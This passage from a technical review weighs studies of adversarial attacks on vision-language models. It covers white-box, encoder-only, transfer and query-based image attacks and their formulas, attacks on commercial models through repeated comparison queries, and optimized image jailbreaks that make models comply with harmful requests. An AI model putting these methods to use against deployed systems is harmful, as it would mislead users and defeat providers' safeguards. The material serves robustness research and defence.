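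The attack was also weak, using 5 to 30 steps depending on the budget. It left LLaVA-13B with 79.0% accuracy at 8/255, whereas 100 steps of PGD left a 13B LLaVA with 34.5% in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' test. Llama's accuracy rose as the budget grew from 8/255 to 128/255. A larger budget allows every change that a smaller one allows, so accuracy can't rise if the search finds the worst image at each budget. LLaVA was still marked correct on 51.4% of questions at 255/255, where the attacker may replace the image entirely. Part of that score probably comes from guessing and from lenient marking, which accepted an answer that contained a reference answer or formed part of one. Even a strong attack would not have isolated the effect of size, because each model had a different encoder, connector and training set.

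### Whether the encoder explains the result

Bhagwatkar and colleagues suggest that the 13B model did no better because the attack corrupts the encoder's output, and a larger language model can't interpret corrupted input. Their other experiments support only half of this explanation.

An experiment that connected the same 7B Vicuna to four encoders supports the view that ordinary encoders offer little protection. The encoders were CLIP, its relative SigLIP, DINOv2, and a network trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. Under FGSM at 8/255, the four models kept between 68% and 81% of their clean COCO scores. Under APGD, none kept more than about 6%. CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from web images and their captions, did slightly better than the others.

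Higher resolution did not consistently improve robustness. At a budget of 8/255, moving CLIP from 224 to 336 pixels per side raised its COCO score under APGD from 6.3 to 12.5, while moving SigLIP from 224 to 384 lowered its score from 7.3 to 6.9. At 4/255, both encoders scored much higher at the lower resolution, with CLIP scoring 87.1 at 224 pixels and 30.2 at 336. Higher resolution gives the attacker more values to change (338,688 instead of 150,528 for CLIP), which may explain the results at 4/255 but doesn't explain CLIP's gain at 8/255.

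The explanation fits less well for VLMs that send the image through two encoders and give the language model both outputs. The team perturbed only the copy that went to DINOv2 and left the other encoder's copy clean. Under APGD, the COCO score fell from 113.8 to 6.0 when the other encoder was CLIP, and from 125.9 to 25.2 when it was SigLIP. The language model still had an accurate description of the image from the clean encoder, so lost information can't account for the bad captions. The attack must have produced DINOv2 features that misled the language model.

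The experiments with prompts support the same conclusion. The team attacked images using the ordinary captioning request, then showed them to the models with a random string of characters in front of the same request. Under APGD at 8/255, the COCO score rose from 12.5 to 94.6 for the 7B model and from 7.0 to 111.7 for the 13B model. LLaVA's encoder never receives the prompt, so its output for each attacked image was the same both times. That output still contained enough information for a nearly normal caption. The attack had produced images that misled one language model given one particular request.

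In this test, the larger model recovered 90% of its clean score and the smaller model 79%. This is an advantage of size, but only when the attacker has prepared for the wrong prompt. In the published version, Bhagwatkar and colleagues repeated the attack with the random string already in place, so that the attacker's gradients took it into account. The scores dropped to 28.2 for the 7B model and 30.3 for the 13B.

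They ran the same check on VQAv2 with a sentence warning that the image might be altered. The warning did not help the 13B model, which scored 30.4% with it and, as the paper reports elsewhere, 33.6% without it. The results appear to show a gain because they list the score without the warning as 26.7%, another figure copied from the 7B model. Malik and colleagues also retested such prompts on ordinary models with their stronger attack and found only marginal gains.

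The type of language model mattered more than its size. The published version adds a comparison of five 7B language models, all connected to the same CLIP encoder. On VQAv2 under APGD at 8/255, Vicuna scored 26.7% and the other four scored between 38.6% and 42.6%. Replacing Vicuna with Mistral, the best of the five, raised the score by 15.9 points, while enlarging Vicuna to 13B raised it by 6.8. On COCO, Mistral scored 28.4 under attack and Vicuna scored 12.5, but at 16/255 Mistral scored 2.4 and Vicuna 13.9. Mistral's advantage on COCO may therefore depend on how well each attack converged. Its advantage on VQAv2 held at all three attack budgets.

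These results suggest a narrower explanation than the team's. The perturbation enters through the encoder, and the language model affects how much harm it does. A larger language model gives no protection because an attacker who has its weights can optimize against it just as easily.

### Attacking the encoder alone

If the encoder is the weak point, an attacker should not need the language model. A team at Thales tested this in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*. The attacker records the encoder's output for a target picture, then changes the source image in 50 small gradient steps to bring its encoder output close to the recorded one. For an untargeted attack, the steps instead move the output as far as possible from its starting point. The language model is not used until the VLM describes the finished image in one sentence. Another language model then judges whether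 the description matches the target or, for untargeted attacks, differs from the original.

The team used 1,000 random image pairs and four small models. Its budgets were 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale (about 13/255 to 51/255), which are large for this literature. The table gives success rates in percent at 0.05 and 0.20.

| Model | Total parameters | Encoder's share | Targeted, 0.05 / 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 / 0.20 |
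|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 3.0B | 14% | 41.2 / 45.9 | 99.8 / 99.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.7B | 18% | 9.2 / 25.0 | 93.7 / 97.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 4.1B | 10% | 2.0 / 1.6 | 93.0 / 97.1 |
| FastVLM-7B | 7.8B | 1.6% | 26.4 / 29.5 | 99.8 / 99.4 |

Phi-3.5-Vision resists targeted attacks unusually well, and the Thales team calls it highly robust. But untargeted attacks succeeded on at least 93% of images for every model, including Phi, so attackers can still make Phi misinterpret an image, though they can't easily make it interpret the image as a chosen one. The targeted success rate on Phi also stayed flat while the budget quadrupled, which often means that the search has stalled. The attack has to match how each model passes encoder output to the language model, and a poor match for Phi would give the same numbers. An attack using gradients through the whole of Phi would show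 whether the model is robust or the attack was poorly matched, but the team reports none.

Model size doesn't predict the results. FastVLM, with about twice the parameters of the others, was easier to steer towards a target than Qwen or Phi and harder than Granite.

The main advantage of attacking only the encoder is that it takes less memory and time. On an 80-gigabyte H100, attacking through the whole VLM used 44% to 47% of the memory, while attacking the encoder alone used 13% to 16%. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, more than 20 minutes of optimization through the whole model produced no successful image, while the encoder-only attack took about 100 seconds. That time comparison covers only one model, and full-model attacks do work on others, as the LLaVA results show.

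Attacking only the vision encoder saves more computation when the language model is larger. The Thales team notes that the 72B version of Qwen2.5-VL has the same vision encoder as the 3B version, and that this encoder makes up only 0.9% of the larger model's parameters. Attacking the encoder therefore takes about as much computation for the 72B model as for the 3B model. The team did not test whether enlarging the language model lowers the attack's success rate.

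The connector between the encoder and the language model may matter as well. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) found that one VLM seemed immune to their attack and attributed this to its connector. They optimized a general-purpose adversarial image against two to four open VLMs, using the models' weights. A separately trained generator then turned this image into a faint pattern (with a budget of 16/255), which they added to ordinary photographs and screenshots. They compared the models' replies to the clean and altered pictures in 6,615 cases, using a text-similarity score to detect substantial changes in wording.

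Replies changed in 100% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2-VL-2B and in 98.6% for DeepSeek-VL-1.3B. For BLIP-2, which has a 2.7B language model, none of the 2,205 replies changed. The attack rarely made any model produce the attacker's chosen phrase. A language model judge found some trace of the phrase in only 50 of the 6,615 replies, and the full phrase in two.

BLIP-2's connector compresses the whole image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. Liu and Lao argue that this bottleneck removes the perturbation and that architecture matters far more than size. The language models they tested had only 1.3 to 3 billion parameters, a narrow range for detecting an effect of size.

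Liu and Lao also list three untested explanations for BLIP-2's result. The generator may produce patterns that don't suit BLIP-2. The software shrinks each image from 448 to 224 pixels per side for BLIP-2, which averages away fine detail. And during the first stage, the other models' gradients may have outweighed BLIP-2's. Liu and Lao did not feed the original adversarial image straight to BLIP-2, which would help separate these causes. A direct gradient attack on each photograph would be a stronger test. Until someone runs one, BLIP-2's result shows only that a particular generated pattern failed against it, which is much weaker than showing that it resists white-box attacks.

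They report that the share of changed replies rose from 50.0% to 66.2% to 74.7% as they optimized against two, three and four models. But they tested each image on the same models they had used to build it. BLIP-2 accounted for almost exactly a half, a third and a quarter of the cases, and its replies never changed, while the other models' replies changed nearly every time. The rise comes from BLIP-2's shrinking share of the cases and doesn't show whether optimizing against more models makes the attack stronger.

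### Encoders trained to resist attack

The strongest evidence that the vision encoder matters comes from experiments that replace it. Malik and colleagues built LLaVA models around a 7B Vicuna and eight different vision encoders, then attacked each model with full access to its weights. The table gives the models' scores on clean images and under the stronger, multi-answer version of APGD at 8/255.

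| Encoder | Adversarial training | COCO, clean / attacked | OK-VQA, clean / attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | none | 121.3 / 1.6 | 56.3 / 0 |
| FARE (ViT-L) | CLIP, retrained on ImageNet | 108.7 / 17.9 | 52.4 / 8.1 |
| Sim-CLIP (ViT-L) | CLIP, retrained on ImageNet | 106.8 / 15.0 | 53.0 / 12.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet only | 77.3 / 11.3 | 45.0 / 8.2 |
| AdvXL-H | web images and captions, then ImageNet | 106.3 / 43.9 | 51.2 / 23.0 |
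| AdvXL-G | web images and captions, then ImageNet | 108.4 / 45.3 | 52.0 / 25.1 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | web images and captions | 120.3 / 53.1 | 53.8 / 26.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | web images and captions | 122.7 / 57.2 | 54.9 / 26.9 |

FARE and Sim-CLIP fine-tune CLIP on attacked images while keeping its output close to the original, so that developers can put it into an existing VLM without retraining the rest. Malik's team argues that this restriction limits how robust the encoder can become. Large-scale training on attacked images paired with captions did much better. AdvXLCLIP-L, trained this way, scored about three times as high as FARE on COCO under attack and lost almost no performance on clean images. It has the same ViT-L design as CLIP, FARE and Sim-CLIP, so parameter count can't explain its lead.

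Model size had a small effect compared with training method. Moving from AdvXLCLIP-L to the larger AdvXLCLIP-H raised the attacked COCO score by 4.1 points and left OK-VQA almost unchanged, while changing the training of a ViT-L from FARE's method to AdvXLCLIP's raised the two scores by 35.2 and 18.5 points. The extra ImageNet stage seems to have hurt performance, since AdvXL-H, which went through it, scored lower on both clean and attacked images than AdvXLCLIP-H, which did not. Training an encoder to sort images into 1,000 classes may cause it to discard details that a caption needs.

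Malik and colleagues conclude that multimodal adversarial pretraining matters more than scale with images alone. They have good evidence that image–text pretraining works at large scale, but their comparison with image-only training is weak. Their image-only example is ViT-B/16, a medium-sized network trained on ImageNet, and no model in the set combines a large encoder with web-scale adversarial training on images without text. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain comes from the captions rather than the quantity of data.

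The team also measured how much an attack changes the encoder's output after the connector has converted it. With ordinary CLIP, the outputs for the attacked and clean images had a cosine similarity of 0.53, where 1 means the same direction. With the team's most robust model, the similarity stayed around 0.95, so the language model receives nearly the same input for attacked and clean images.

Further adversarial training of the VLM then helped a little. Starting from AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the average captioning score under the stronger attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and average question-answering accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%, but lowered the clean captioning score from 96.1 to 92.1. Starting from ordinary CLIP, the same procedure cut the clean captioning score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left scores under attack at zero. The procedure worked best when it trained only the connector and the language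 model. Updating the robust encoder as well lowered the captioning score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

Training on attacked images made with one gradient step gave almost the same captioning score as training with three steps, 42.1 against 43.5. In the classifiers that Mądry and colleagues tested, however, one-step training gave no resistance to PGD. The results probably differ because Malik's team began with an encoder that already resisted iterative attacks, so one-step training had much less robustness to add.

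A robust encoder also helped OpenFlamingo-7B, which uses a different language model and connector. Targeted attacks of 10,000 APGD steps, which try to make the model output a chosen caption, succeeded almost every time against LLaVA with ordinary CLIP. FARE resisted some of these attacks at 4/255 but few at 8/255, while the models built on AdvXLCLIP-L resisted most of them at both budgets. That test used only 25 images with three target captions each.

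*Double Visual Defense* (2025), a separate project, likewise reports that LLaVA with an encoder adversarially pretrained on web-scale data is more robust than LLaVA with FARE. It also adds a second round of adversarial training during instruction tuning. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025), an earlier paper by Malik's team, reports that large robust encoders doubled average robustness in captioning, multiplied it by 1.5 in question answering, and improved robustness against image jailbreaks by more than 10%. In the 2026 study, the team's robust models also produced much less toxic text under white-box jailbreak attacks, although the team had not trained them against jailbreaks.

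## Transferred and query-based attacks on smaller and larger models

Developers of the strongest commercial models don't release the weights, so attackers have to use transfer or query-based attacks. Besides the victim's own vulnerability, the success of a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate resembles the victim, and the success of a query-based attack depends on how much the attacker can learn from the victim's replies. Both the resemblance and the information in the replies can change with model size. This matters because the claim that larger VLMs are less susceptible and the claim that they are easier to attack both come from black-box studies.

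### Matching features on a surrogate

Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*, worked out a method that later transfer attacks on VLMs build on. The attacker chooses a sentence that the victim should output and has an image generator draw it. The attacker then changes the original photograph until a surrogate's image encoder gives it nearly the same output as the drawing. With f for the surrogate's encoder, x for the photograph and x_t for the drawing, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes

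f(x + δ) · f(x_t)

as large as possible while ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. This resembles the Thales team's attack on the encoder alone, except that f belongs to a public model such as CLIP and not to the victim. Zhao's team used 100 steps of PGD at a budget of 8/255.

This procedure does not use the victim model, so it works only if the victim's encoder responds to the perturbation roughly as the surrogate's does. Zhao and colleagues write that such attacks are "heavily dependent on the similarity between the victim and surrogate models".

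Fitting the surrogate more closely can even make an attack work less well on other models. The team also tried matching the photograph directly to the target sentence, using CLIP's text encoder instead of a drawing. On one CLIP surrogate, this raised the similarity between image and sentence from 0.142 to 0.570, while matching the drawing raised it only to 0.302. But matching the drawing worked better on all six victim models. The team suspects that the text version overfits to quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share.

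They scored each victim model by the similarity between its answer and the target sentence, measured with CLIP's text encoders. Answers to clean images are unrelated to the target but still score about 0.39 to 0.46, so an attack's effect is its gain over that level.

| Victim | Parameters | Clean image | After transfer | After transfer and queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 0.2B | 0.450 | 0.755 | 0.846 |
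| UniDiffuser | 1.4B | 0.402 | 0.700 | 0.743 |
| Img2Prompt | 1.7B | 0.461 | 0.476 | 0.791 |
| BLIP-2 | 3.7B | 0.452 | 0.543 | 0.638 |
| LLaVA | 13.3B | 0.388 | 0.400 | 0.542 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 14.1B | 0.417 | 0.522 | 0.614 |

Transfer attacks raised the scores of the two smallest models most, but BLIP was also one of the surrogate models, so its result may reflect an attack on the surrogate itself. Otherwise, the gains don't follow size. UniDiffuser and Img2Prompt are nearly the same size, yet transfer raised UniDiffuser's score by 0.298 and Img2Prompt's by 0.015. LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both use a 13B Vicuna, but LLaVA gained 0.012 and MiniGPT-4 gained 0.105. MiniGPT-4 uses BLIP-2's image encoder, and its gain is close to BLIP-2's 0.091 although it has nearly four times the parameters.

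The last column adds a query-based stage. Starting from the transferred image, the attacker makes many small random changes δₙ, asks the victim to describe each version, and measures how close each description comes to the target. If S is that closeness, the attacker can estimate its gradient without seeing any weights:

∇S(x) ≈ (1/(Nσ)) · Σₙ [S(x + σδₙ) − S(x)] · δₙ

Here σ sets the size of the random changes. Each change is weighted by how much it helped, so the average points roughly in a direction that increases the attack's objective. With N = 100 replies per estimate and eight steps, the attack takes about 800 queries per image.

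The transferred images had little effect on Img2Prompt, but its score rose from 0.476 to 0.791 when the attacker could use its responses. LLaVA's score rose from 0.400 to 0.542. Low transfer to these two models was therefore weak evidence of robustness, because attacks that used the models' own responses were much more effective.

### Chain of Attack and the two LLaVA models

Xie and colleagues extended this method in Chain of Attack, which also runs 100 steps of PGD at 8/255 on a single surrogate, CLIP ViT-B/16. At each step, a small public captioning model describes the current image. The attack combines the vectors of the image and its description, then moves the combination towards the target's and away from the original's.

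The targeted attack success rate was 98.4% on the lightweight captioning model ViECap, 56.8% on SmallCap, another lightweight captioning model, 94.2% on UniDiffuser, 14.5% on LLaVA-1.5 7B, and 12.3% on LLaVA-1.5 13B. The team concluded from these results that models with more parameters are less susceptible.

These rates include half credit for captions that match neither the original nor the target. Xie's team also reports the share of images that fooled the model at all, whether or not the caption matched the target. If A is the average score and B is this share, the share of images whose captions matched the target is 2A − B.

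| Victim | Average score (A), % | Fooled at all (B), % | Reached the target (2A − B), % |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViECap | 98.4 | 99.5 | 97.3 |
| SmallCap | 56.8 | 66.5 | 47.1 |
| UniDiffuser | 94.2 | 98.9 | 89.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.5 | 28.4 | 0.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 12.3 | 24.3 | 0.3 |

By this calculation, the attack almost never made either LLaVA model give the target caption. Nearly all of the 14.5% and 12.3% comes from half credit for captions that were wrong but did not match the target.

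The gap between LLaVA and the other models is therefore wider than the published rates suggest, but these results don't establish its cause. The other three victims appear to read images through ViT-B versions of CLIP, the same size class as the surrogate, though Xie and colleagues don't list the encoders. LLaVA-1.5 uses the larger CLIP ViT-L. So the models that resisted the attack had both a bigger language model and an encoder less like the surrogate. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 32/255 only raised LLaVA-7B's similarity to the target from 48.7 to 49.3 on a scale of 100. The larger budget would probably have helped more if the attack had been pushing LLaVA's encoder in a useful direction.

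Only the two LLaVA models can be compared to test the effect of language-model size, because they share an encoder. The table lists every attack the team ran on them, with the average score before the slash and the share fooled at all after it. MF-it and MF-ii are Zhao's text-matching and drawing-matching attacks, and the first two rows are other published transfer attacks.

| Attack | LLaVA-7B, % | LLaVA-13B, % |
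|---|---|---|
| AttackBard | 2.0 / 3.7 | 2.6 / 4.8 |
| Mix.Attack | 1.7 / 3.0 | 0.9 / 1.5 |
| MF-it | 3.0 / 5.6 | 2.7 / 5.0 |
| MF-ii | 2.6 / 4.7 | 3.6 / 6.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 14.5 / 28.4 | 12.3 / 24.3 |

The 13B model did slightly worse than the 7B under two of the five attacks, including MF-ii, and slightly better under the other three. The first four rows may be weak evidence either way, because a few percent could be the judge's ordinary error rate. The judge is a language model that compares two captions, so it will sometimes call a harmless difference an error, and the team gives no rate for clean images.

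In Chain of Attack, the 13B model was fooled 4.1 percentage points less often than the 7B model. With 1,000 images per model, that gap is about twice its standard error, which is borderline evidence at best, and the choice of settings weakens it further. Chain of Attack tried five values on LLaVA-7B for a parameter that weights the image against its description. The main results use the value that gave a similarity to the target of 48.7, while the other four gave 45.4 to 46.2. The 13B model scored 45.8, within the range of those four, but the published comparison of settings doesn't include it. The 7B model may look weaker partly because the attack was tuned more heavily against it.

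Some of the supporting figures are also doubtful. For both AttackBard and Mix.Attack, the 7B and 13B models have the same five similarity scores and the same average to one decimal place, although their success rates differ. Two different language models are unlikely to match this closely, so one set of scores is probably a copy of the other, as with many of the 13B figures in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tables.

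### Asking the victim to compare two images

Zhang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about size with an attack that needs no surrogate. It starts from a clean image and repeatedly changes a randomly placed square patch, within a budget of 32/255. After each change, the attacker shows the victim the image before and after, and asks which one is less likely to contain the object. The attacker keeps the change only if the victim picks the new version. The search stops after at most 1,000 queries. They report averages of 5 to 450 queries across their image attacks and two kinds of text attack.

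The method depends on comparisons because the model's own confidence ratings are too coarse to register a small improvement. When the team asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B to rate its confidence from 1 to 100, it nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95. Comparisons worked better. The team checked them against the model's internal scores, which were available because Qwen's weights are public. The model sometimes wrongly preferred the new image, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it failed to notice a real improvement, which wastes queries but does not undo the attacker's progress.

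On Qwen2.5-VL, this attack succeeded on 5.3% of images at 3B, 21.0% at 7B and 47.4% at 72B. On Llama 3.2 Vision, it succeeded on 26.3% at 11B and 28.1% at 90B. The team also ran a transfer attack built on three CLIP models. Attackers often prefer a small ensemble like this to a single surrogate. Without any queries, it succeeded on 66.6%, 68.4% and 75.5% of images for the three Qwen sizes, and on 57.9% and 63.2% for the two Llama sizes. All these attacks were untargeted. The table converts the rates to counts out of 57 images. Its last column gives results for an attacker who can see the probabilities the victim model assigns to its answers, which some providers publish.

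| Victim | Comparisons only | Transfer only | Transfer, then comparisons | Probabilities visible, no transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3 | 38 | 38 | 53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12 | 39 | 41 | 55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 27 | 43 | 44 | 47 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 15 | 33 | 41 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 16 | 36 | 40 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 29 | 53 | 54 | 50 |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 | 41 | 46 | not available |
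| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 26 | 20 | 34 | not available |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 8 | 28 | 32 | not available |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15 | 18 | 37 | not available |

Under the comparison attack, the count rises across the Qwen sizes from 3 to 12 to 27 out of 57, and a gap as large as 3 against 27 would almost never arise by chance. The Llama counts, 15 and 16, differ by only one image, so they don't support the team's statement that the same pattern holds in that family.

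The transfer-only results for Qwen are much closer together, at 38, 39 and 43. The models were tested on the same images, so the evidence for a size effect would be strongest if every image that fooled the 3B model also fooled the 72B. Even then, the five extra images that fooled the 72B would give a p-value of 0.06. The Llama difference, 33 against 36, is smaller still. These counts are compatible with no size effect in transfer, or with a modest one in which larger models do worse.

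### Why the larger model helped its attacker

Zhang and colleagues attribute the Qwen trend to calibration, meaning how accurately a model identifies which of two images is closer to fooling it. In their explanation, a larger model is better calibrated and so gives the attacker better directions. At the opposite extreme, the 3B model kept choosing the first image, even when the team swapped the order. The search accepts a change only when the victim picks the new image, so the attacker makes almost no progress against a victim that always picks the old one. Starting from the transferred image didn't help, and the count stayed at 38.

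This explanation means that the 3B model gives attackers poor guidance, not necessarily that it is hard to fool. In the last column, where the attacker could read probabilities directly, the attack fooled the 3B model on 53 of 57 images and the 72B model on 47. The attacker no longer depended on the model's judgement, and the trend with size disappeared or slightly reversed. The difference is too small to establish a reversal, but the results rule out the large robustness advantage for the small model that the comparison attack seemed to show.

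The reversal is large for Llama, where the probability-based attack succeeded on 26 images against the 11B model and 6 against the 90B. However, the search probably stalled on the 90B model, so the low count is weak evidence of robustness. An attack that used only the 90B model's comparisons of two images succeeded on 16, and exact probabilities should guide a search at least as well as comparisons. When the probability-based attack started from the transferred image, it succeeded on nearly as many images for the 90B model (46) as for the 11B (48).

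The commercial models also show no simple trend. Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, but it sells Haiku as its small model, Sonnet as its middle one and Opus as its large one. The comparison attack fooled Haiku 3.5 on 26 images, Opus 4 on 15 and Sonnet 3.7 on 8. These models come from different generations, so the results don't show that small Claude models are easier to fool. The same attack fooled GPT-5 mini on 20 images and the older GPT-4o mini on 29.

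Targeted attacks give some support to the claim that a more capable victim model helps the attacker. They require the victim to judge which image looks more like the wrong object and less like the right one. Without access to probabilities, the method failed on every Qwen and Llama model, but on GPT-5 mini it raised success from 70.1% with the transfer attack alone to 79.0%. That gain was only five images, from 40 to 45.

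The budget also limits what we can conclude from these results about subtle attacks. At 32/255, the changes are four times the size used in most of the white-box tests. In one logged run on a picture of a fish, GPT-5 mini explained its choice by saying that a purple square covered part of the fish. The model had detected the alteration, and it still helped the attacker.

### Altered pictures with altered captions

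A newer study, *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent commercial models, but what it measures is less clear. It introduced SimVLA, a transfer attack on pairs of pictures and captions. The attack replaces one word of the caption and then perturbs the picture by at most 2/255 in 10 steps, so that the two no longer seem to match. The surrogate is ALBEF, a relatively small image-text matching model. The team sent 5,000 altered pairs from Flickr30k to each model, asked whether the text matched the picture, and counted the attack as successful if the model answered no. The table shows success rates in percent for SimVLA and three earlier attacks of the same type, with the smaller model first.

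| Victims | SGA | DRA | SA-AET | SimVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B / 7B | 64.7 / 66.6 | 50.3 / 51.1 | 52.3 / 51.4 | 68.8 / 70.6 |
| GPT-4.1 nano / mini | 69.0 / 68.6 | 61.5 / 61.6 | 62.0 / 61.4 | 72.8 / 72.4 |
| GPT-5 nano / mini | 32.9 / 47.4 | 18.1 / 22.9 | 18.0 / 22.7 | 34.6 / 49.5 |

Qwen's two sizes differ by less than two points under every attack, and which one is more vulnerable depends on the attack. GPT-4.1 nano and mini are closer still. Only the GPT-5 pair differs clearly, and the larger model seems easier to attack, by 5 to 15 points. Generation matters more than size, since both GPT-5 models score far below both GPT-4.1 models. On the first 1,000 pairs, SimVLA succeeded 56.4% of the time against GPT-5.4 and 45.2% against GPT-5.5.

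The success measure makes the GPT-5 difference hard to interpret. If the attack replaces "dog" with another noun, the caption may no longer match the picture, and "no match" would be the right answer. Ren and colleagues told the models to overlook small differences, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. They report no rate for the original pairs and no test of the altered pictures with their original captions. A larger model that is more sensitive to details in captions would reject more altered pairs and so appear easier to fool.

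The team's other experiments suggest that the changed word accounts for much of the attack's success. In these, the victim has to retrieve the right caption for a picture, and the attack succeeds when that caption no longer ranks first. With ALBEF as surrogate and a CLIP model as victim, SimVLA succeeded 52.5% of the time. Halving the limit on pixel changes to 1/255 lowered this only to 47.6%, while replacing a second word raised it to 69.3%. The attack also succeeded about as often against FARE, the adversarially trained CLIP (52.2%), as against ordinary CLIP. If pixel changes caused most of the errors, FARE would probably have resisted the attack better, since it was trained to withstand them.

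### Changes to an image's fine texture

*On the Reliability of Vision-Language Models Under Adversarial Frequency-Domain Perturbations* (Vice, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) used a different query-based attack to compare model sizes. A Fourier transform splits an image into wave patterns, from coarse ones that carry overall shapes to fine ones that carry texture. The attacker adds noise to a chosen band of patterns, converts the result back into an image and feeds it to the victim model. At each of up to five steps, the attacker tries 10 or 20 versions and keeps the one that changes the victim's reply the most. The team limited the strength of the noise and the share of patterns it affected, so these limits can't be directly converted into the pixel limits used in the other studies.

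They used the attack to change a model's caption and its rating, on a ten-point scale, of how likely a picture is to be a real photograph. They pushed the ratings of real photographs down and those of generated pictures up.

Averaged over ten sets of images, the ratings of the 6.7B version of BLIP-2 moved by about 1.1 points, compared with about 0.2 for the 2.7B version. Vice and colleagues suggest that a larger model has a richer internal representation, which makes it more likely that one of the random candidates will shift its output.

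The starting ratings suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the 2.7B model changed less because it rated almost every picture as real, not because it resisted the attack. It rated one set of generated pictures 9.99 out of 10, so an attack meant to make them seem more real could barely raise the rating. The 6.7B model gave most sets a rating between 3 and 6, where a small push can change the answer a lot. Two sets of real photographs, Flickr30k and ImageNet, also account for more than half of the 6.7B model's total change. Without them, its average change falls from 1.1 to about 0.5.

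For captions, model size made little difference. The team measured how far each caption's meaning drifted, where 0 means no change. Averaged over the ten sets, the drift was 0.173 for the 2B version of Qwen2-VL and 0.175 for the 7B version. For BLIP-2, it was 0.119 at 2.7B and 0.102 at 6.7B. The gap between the two families was several times larger than the gap between sizes within either one. The team attributes the gap between families partly to Qwen's longer captions, which leave more text for an attack to alter.

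### Size or similarity to the surrogate

The transfer results suggest that vulnerability depends on the vision encoder. The three Qwen2.5-VL models in Zhang's study span a 24-fold range of parameters, but according to the Thales team, the smallest and largest have the same vision encoder. The same transferred images fooled the three models on 38, 39 and 43 of 57 pictures. Across companies, the number ranged from 18 for Claude Opus 4 to 53 for GPT-4o mini.

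Zhang and colleagues infer from the high transfer rate that OpenAI's models use an encoder very similar to the public CLIP models. That is plausible, since OpenAI created CLIP, but the inference can't be used to show that similar encoders cause transfer, because the transfer rate is the only sign that the encoders are similar. A better test would keep the victim model fixed and change the surrogate.

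Ren and colleagues ran such a test on smaller models, attacking each one with images and captions built using each of the others. ALBEF and a related model, TCL, combine image and text inside one network, while CLIP encodes them separately. The table gives SimVLA's success rates, in percent, on finding the right caption in Flickr30k.

| Victim | Built on ALBEF | Built on TCL | Built on CLIP (ViT) | Built on CLIP (CNN) |
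|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBEF | the victim itself | 63.9 | 22.0 | 22.1 |
| TCL | 63.7 | the victim itself | 23.2 | 25.9 |
| CLIP (ViT) | 52.5 | 47.6 | the victim itself | 50.6 |
| CLIP (CNN) | 56.7 | 55.8 | 55.6 | the victim itself |

Against ALBEF, an attack built on TCL succeeded almost three times as often as one built on either CLIP model. The victim and its size were the same in each case, so only the surrogate can explain the difference. The altered word probably isn't the reason, because an older text-only attack fooled ALBEF 9% to 12% of the time whichever surrogate guided it. For the two CLIP victims, however, the choice of surrogate hardly mattered. Similarity between surrogate and victim can greatly affect transfer, but it doesn't always.

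The evidence that language-model size affects transfer is weaker. With the same encoder, the larger model did slightly better against transferred images in one comparison (LLaVA under Chain of Attack) and slightly worse in another (Qwen), and both differences could be chance. The drop from 98% to 12% behind Xie's conclusion appears only when the encoder changes too. Encoder similarity to the surrogate therefore better explains the large differences in transfer, though none of these teams measured it. Testing this would require measuring that similarity and using the same images to attack VLMs that share a language model but have different encoders. The results would apply only to wrong captions and answers, since image jailbreaks have a different goal and may transfer differently.

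## How the number of surrogate models affects transfer

An attacker who can't copy the victim's encoder can still optimize an adversarial image against several surrogates at once. An image that fools many different models probably exploits something they have in common, so it is more likely to fool a model it wasn't optimized against. The idea predates VLMs. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), a targeted attack on image classifiers succeeded more often as the number of surrogates grew from 4 to 10 to 20. That attack also used the victim's scores, so it did not rely on the surrogates alone.

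For VLMs, the effect of extra surrogates depends on the attacker's goal. Jailbreak images built with eight VLMs as surrogates failed against nearly every other VLM, but attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture work better with each added surrogate.

### Image jailbreaks built on one model or eight

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of jailbreaks. The researchers studied more than 40 open VLMs, 18 of which they built themselves, with language models from 2B to 13B. Most of the VLMs pair a Vicuna, Llama, Gemma or Mistral language model with CLIP, SigLIP, or both SigLIP and DINOv2. This let the researchers check whether an image transfers between two models that share an encoder or a language model.

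Each attack looks for one image that makes the attacked models comply with any harmful request. With n numbering pairs of a harmful request and a harmful answer, and m numbering the attacked models, the attacker minimizes

L(image) = − Σₙ Σₘ log Pₘ(answerₙ | requestₙ, image)

This is the training loss used in other gradient attacks, summed over the models, with a harmful answer as the target. The team took 50,000 gradient steps per image with no perturbation budget, so every colour value in a 512 × 512 image could take any of its 256 levels. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and how useful each reply was, and the team converted the ratings to a 0–100% scale. They also tried two automatic safety classifiers but dropped them because the classifiers often disagreed with the team's own judgments.

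The team built attack images on 30 VLMs, one at a time. Each attack succeeded on its own model in under 500 steps, whether or not the language model had gone through safety training, and the attacks worked as reliably on 13B models as on 2B ones. The same images had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same encoder or language model.

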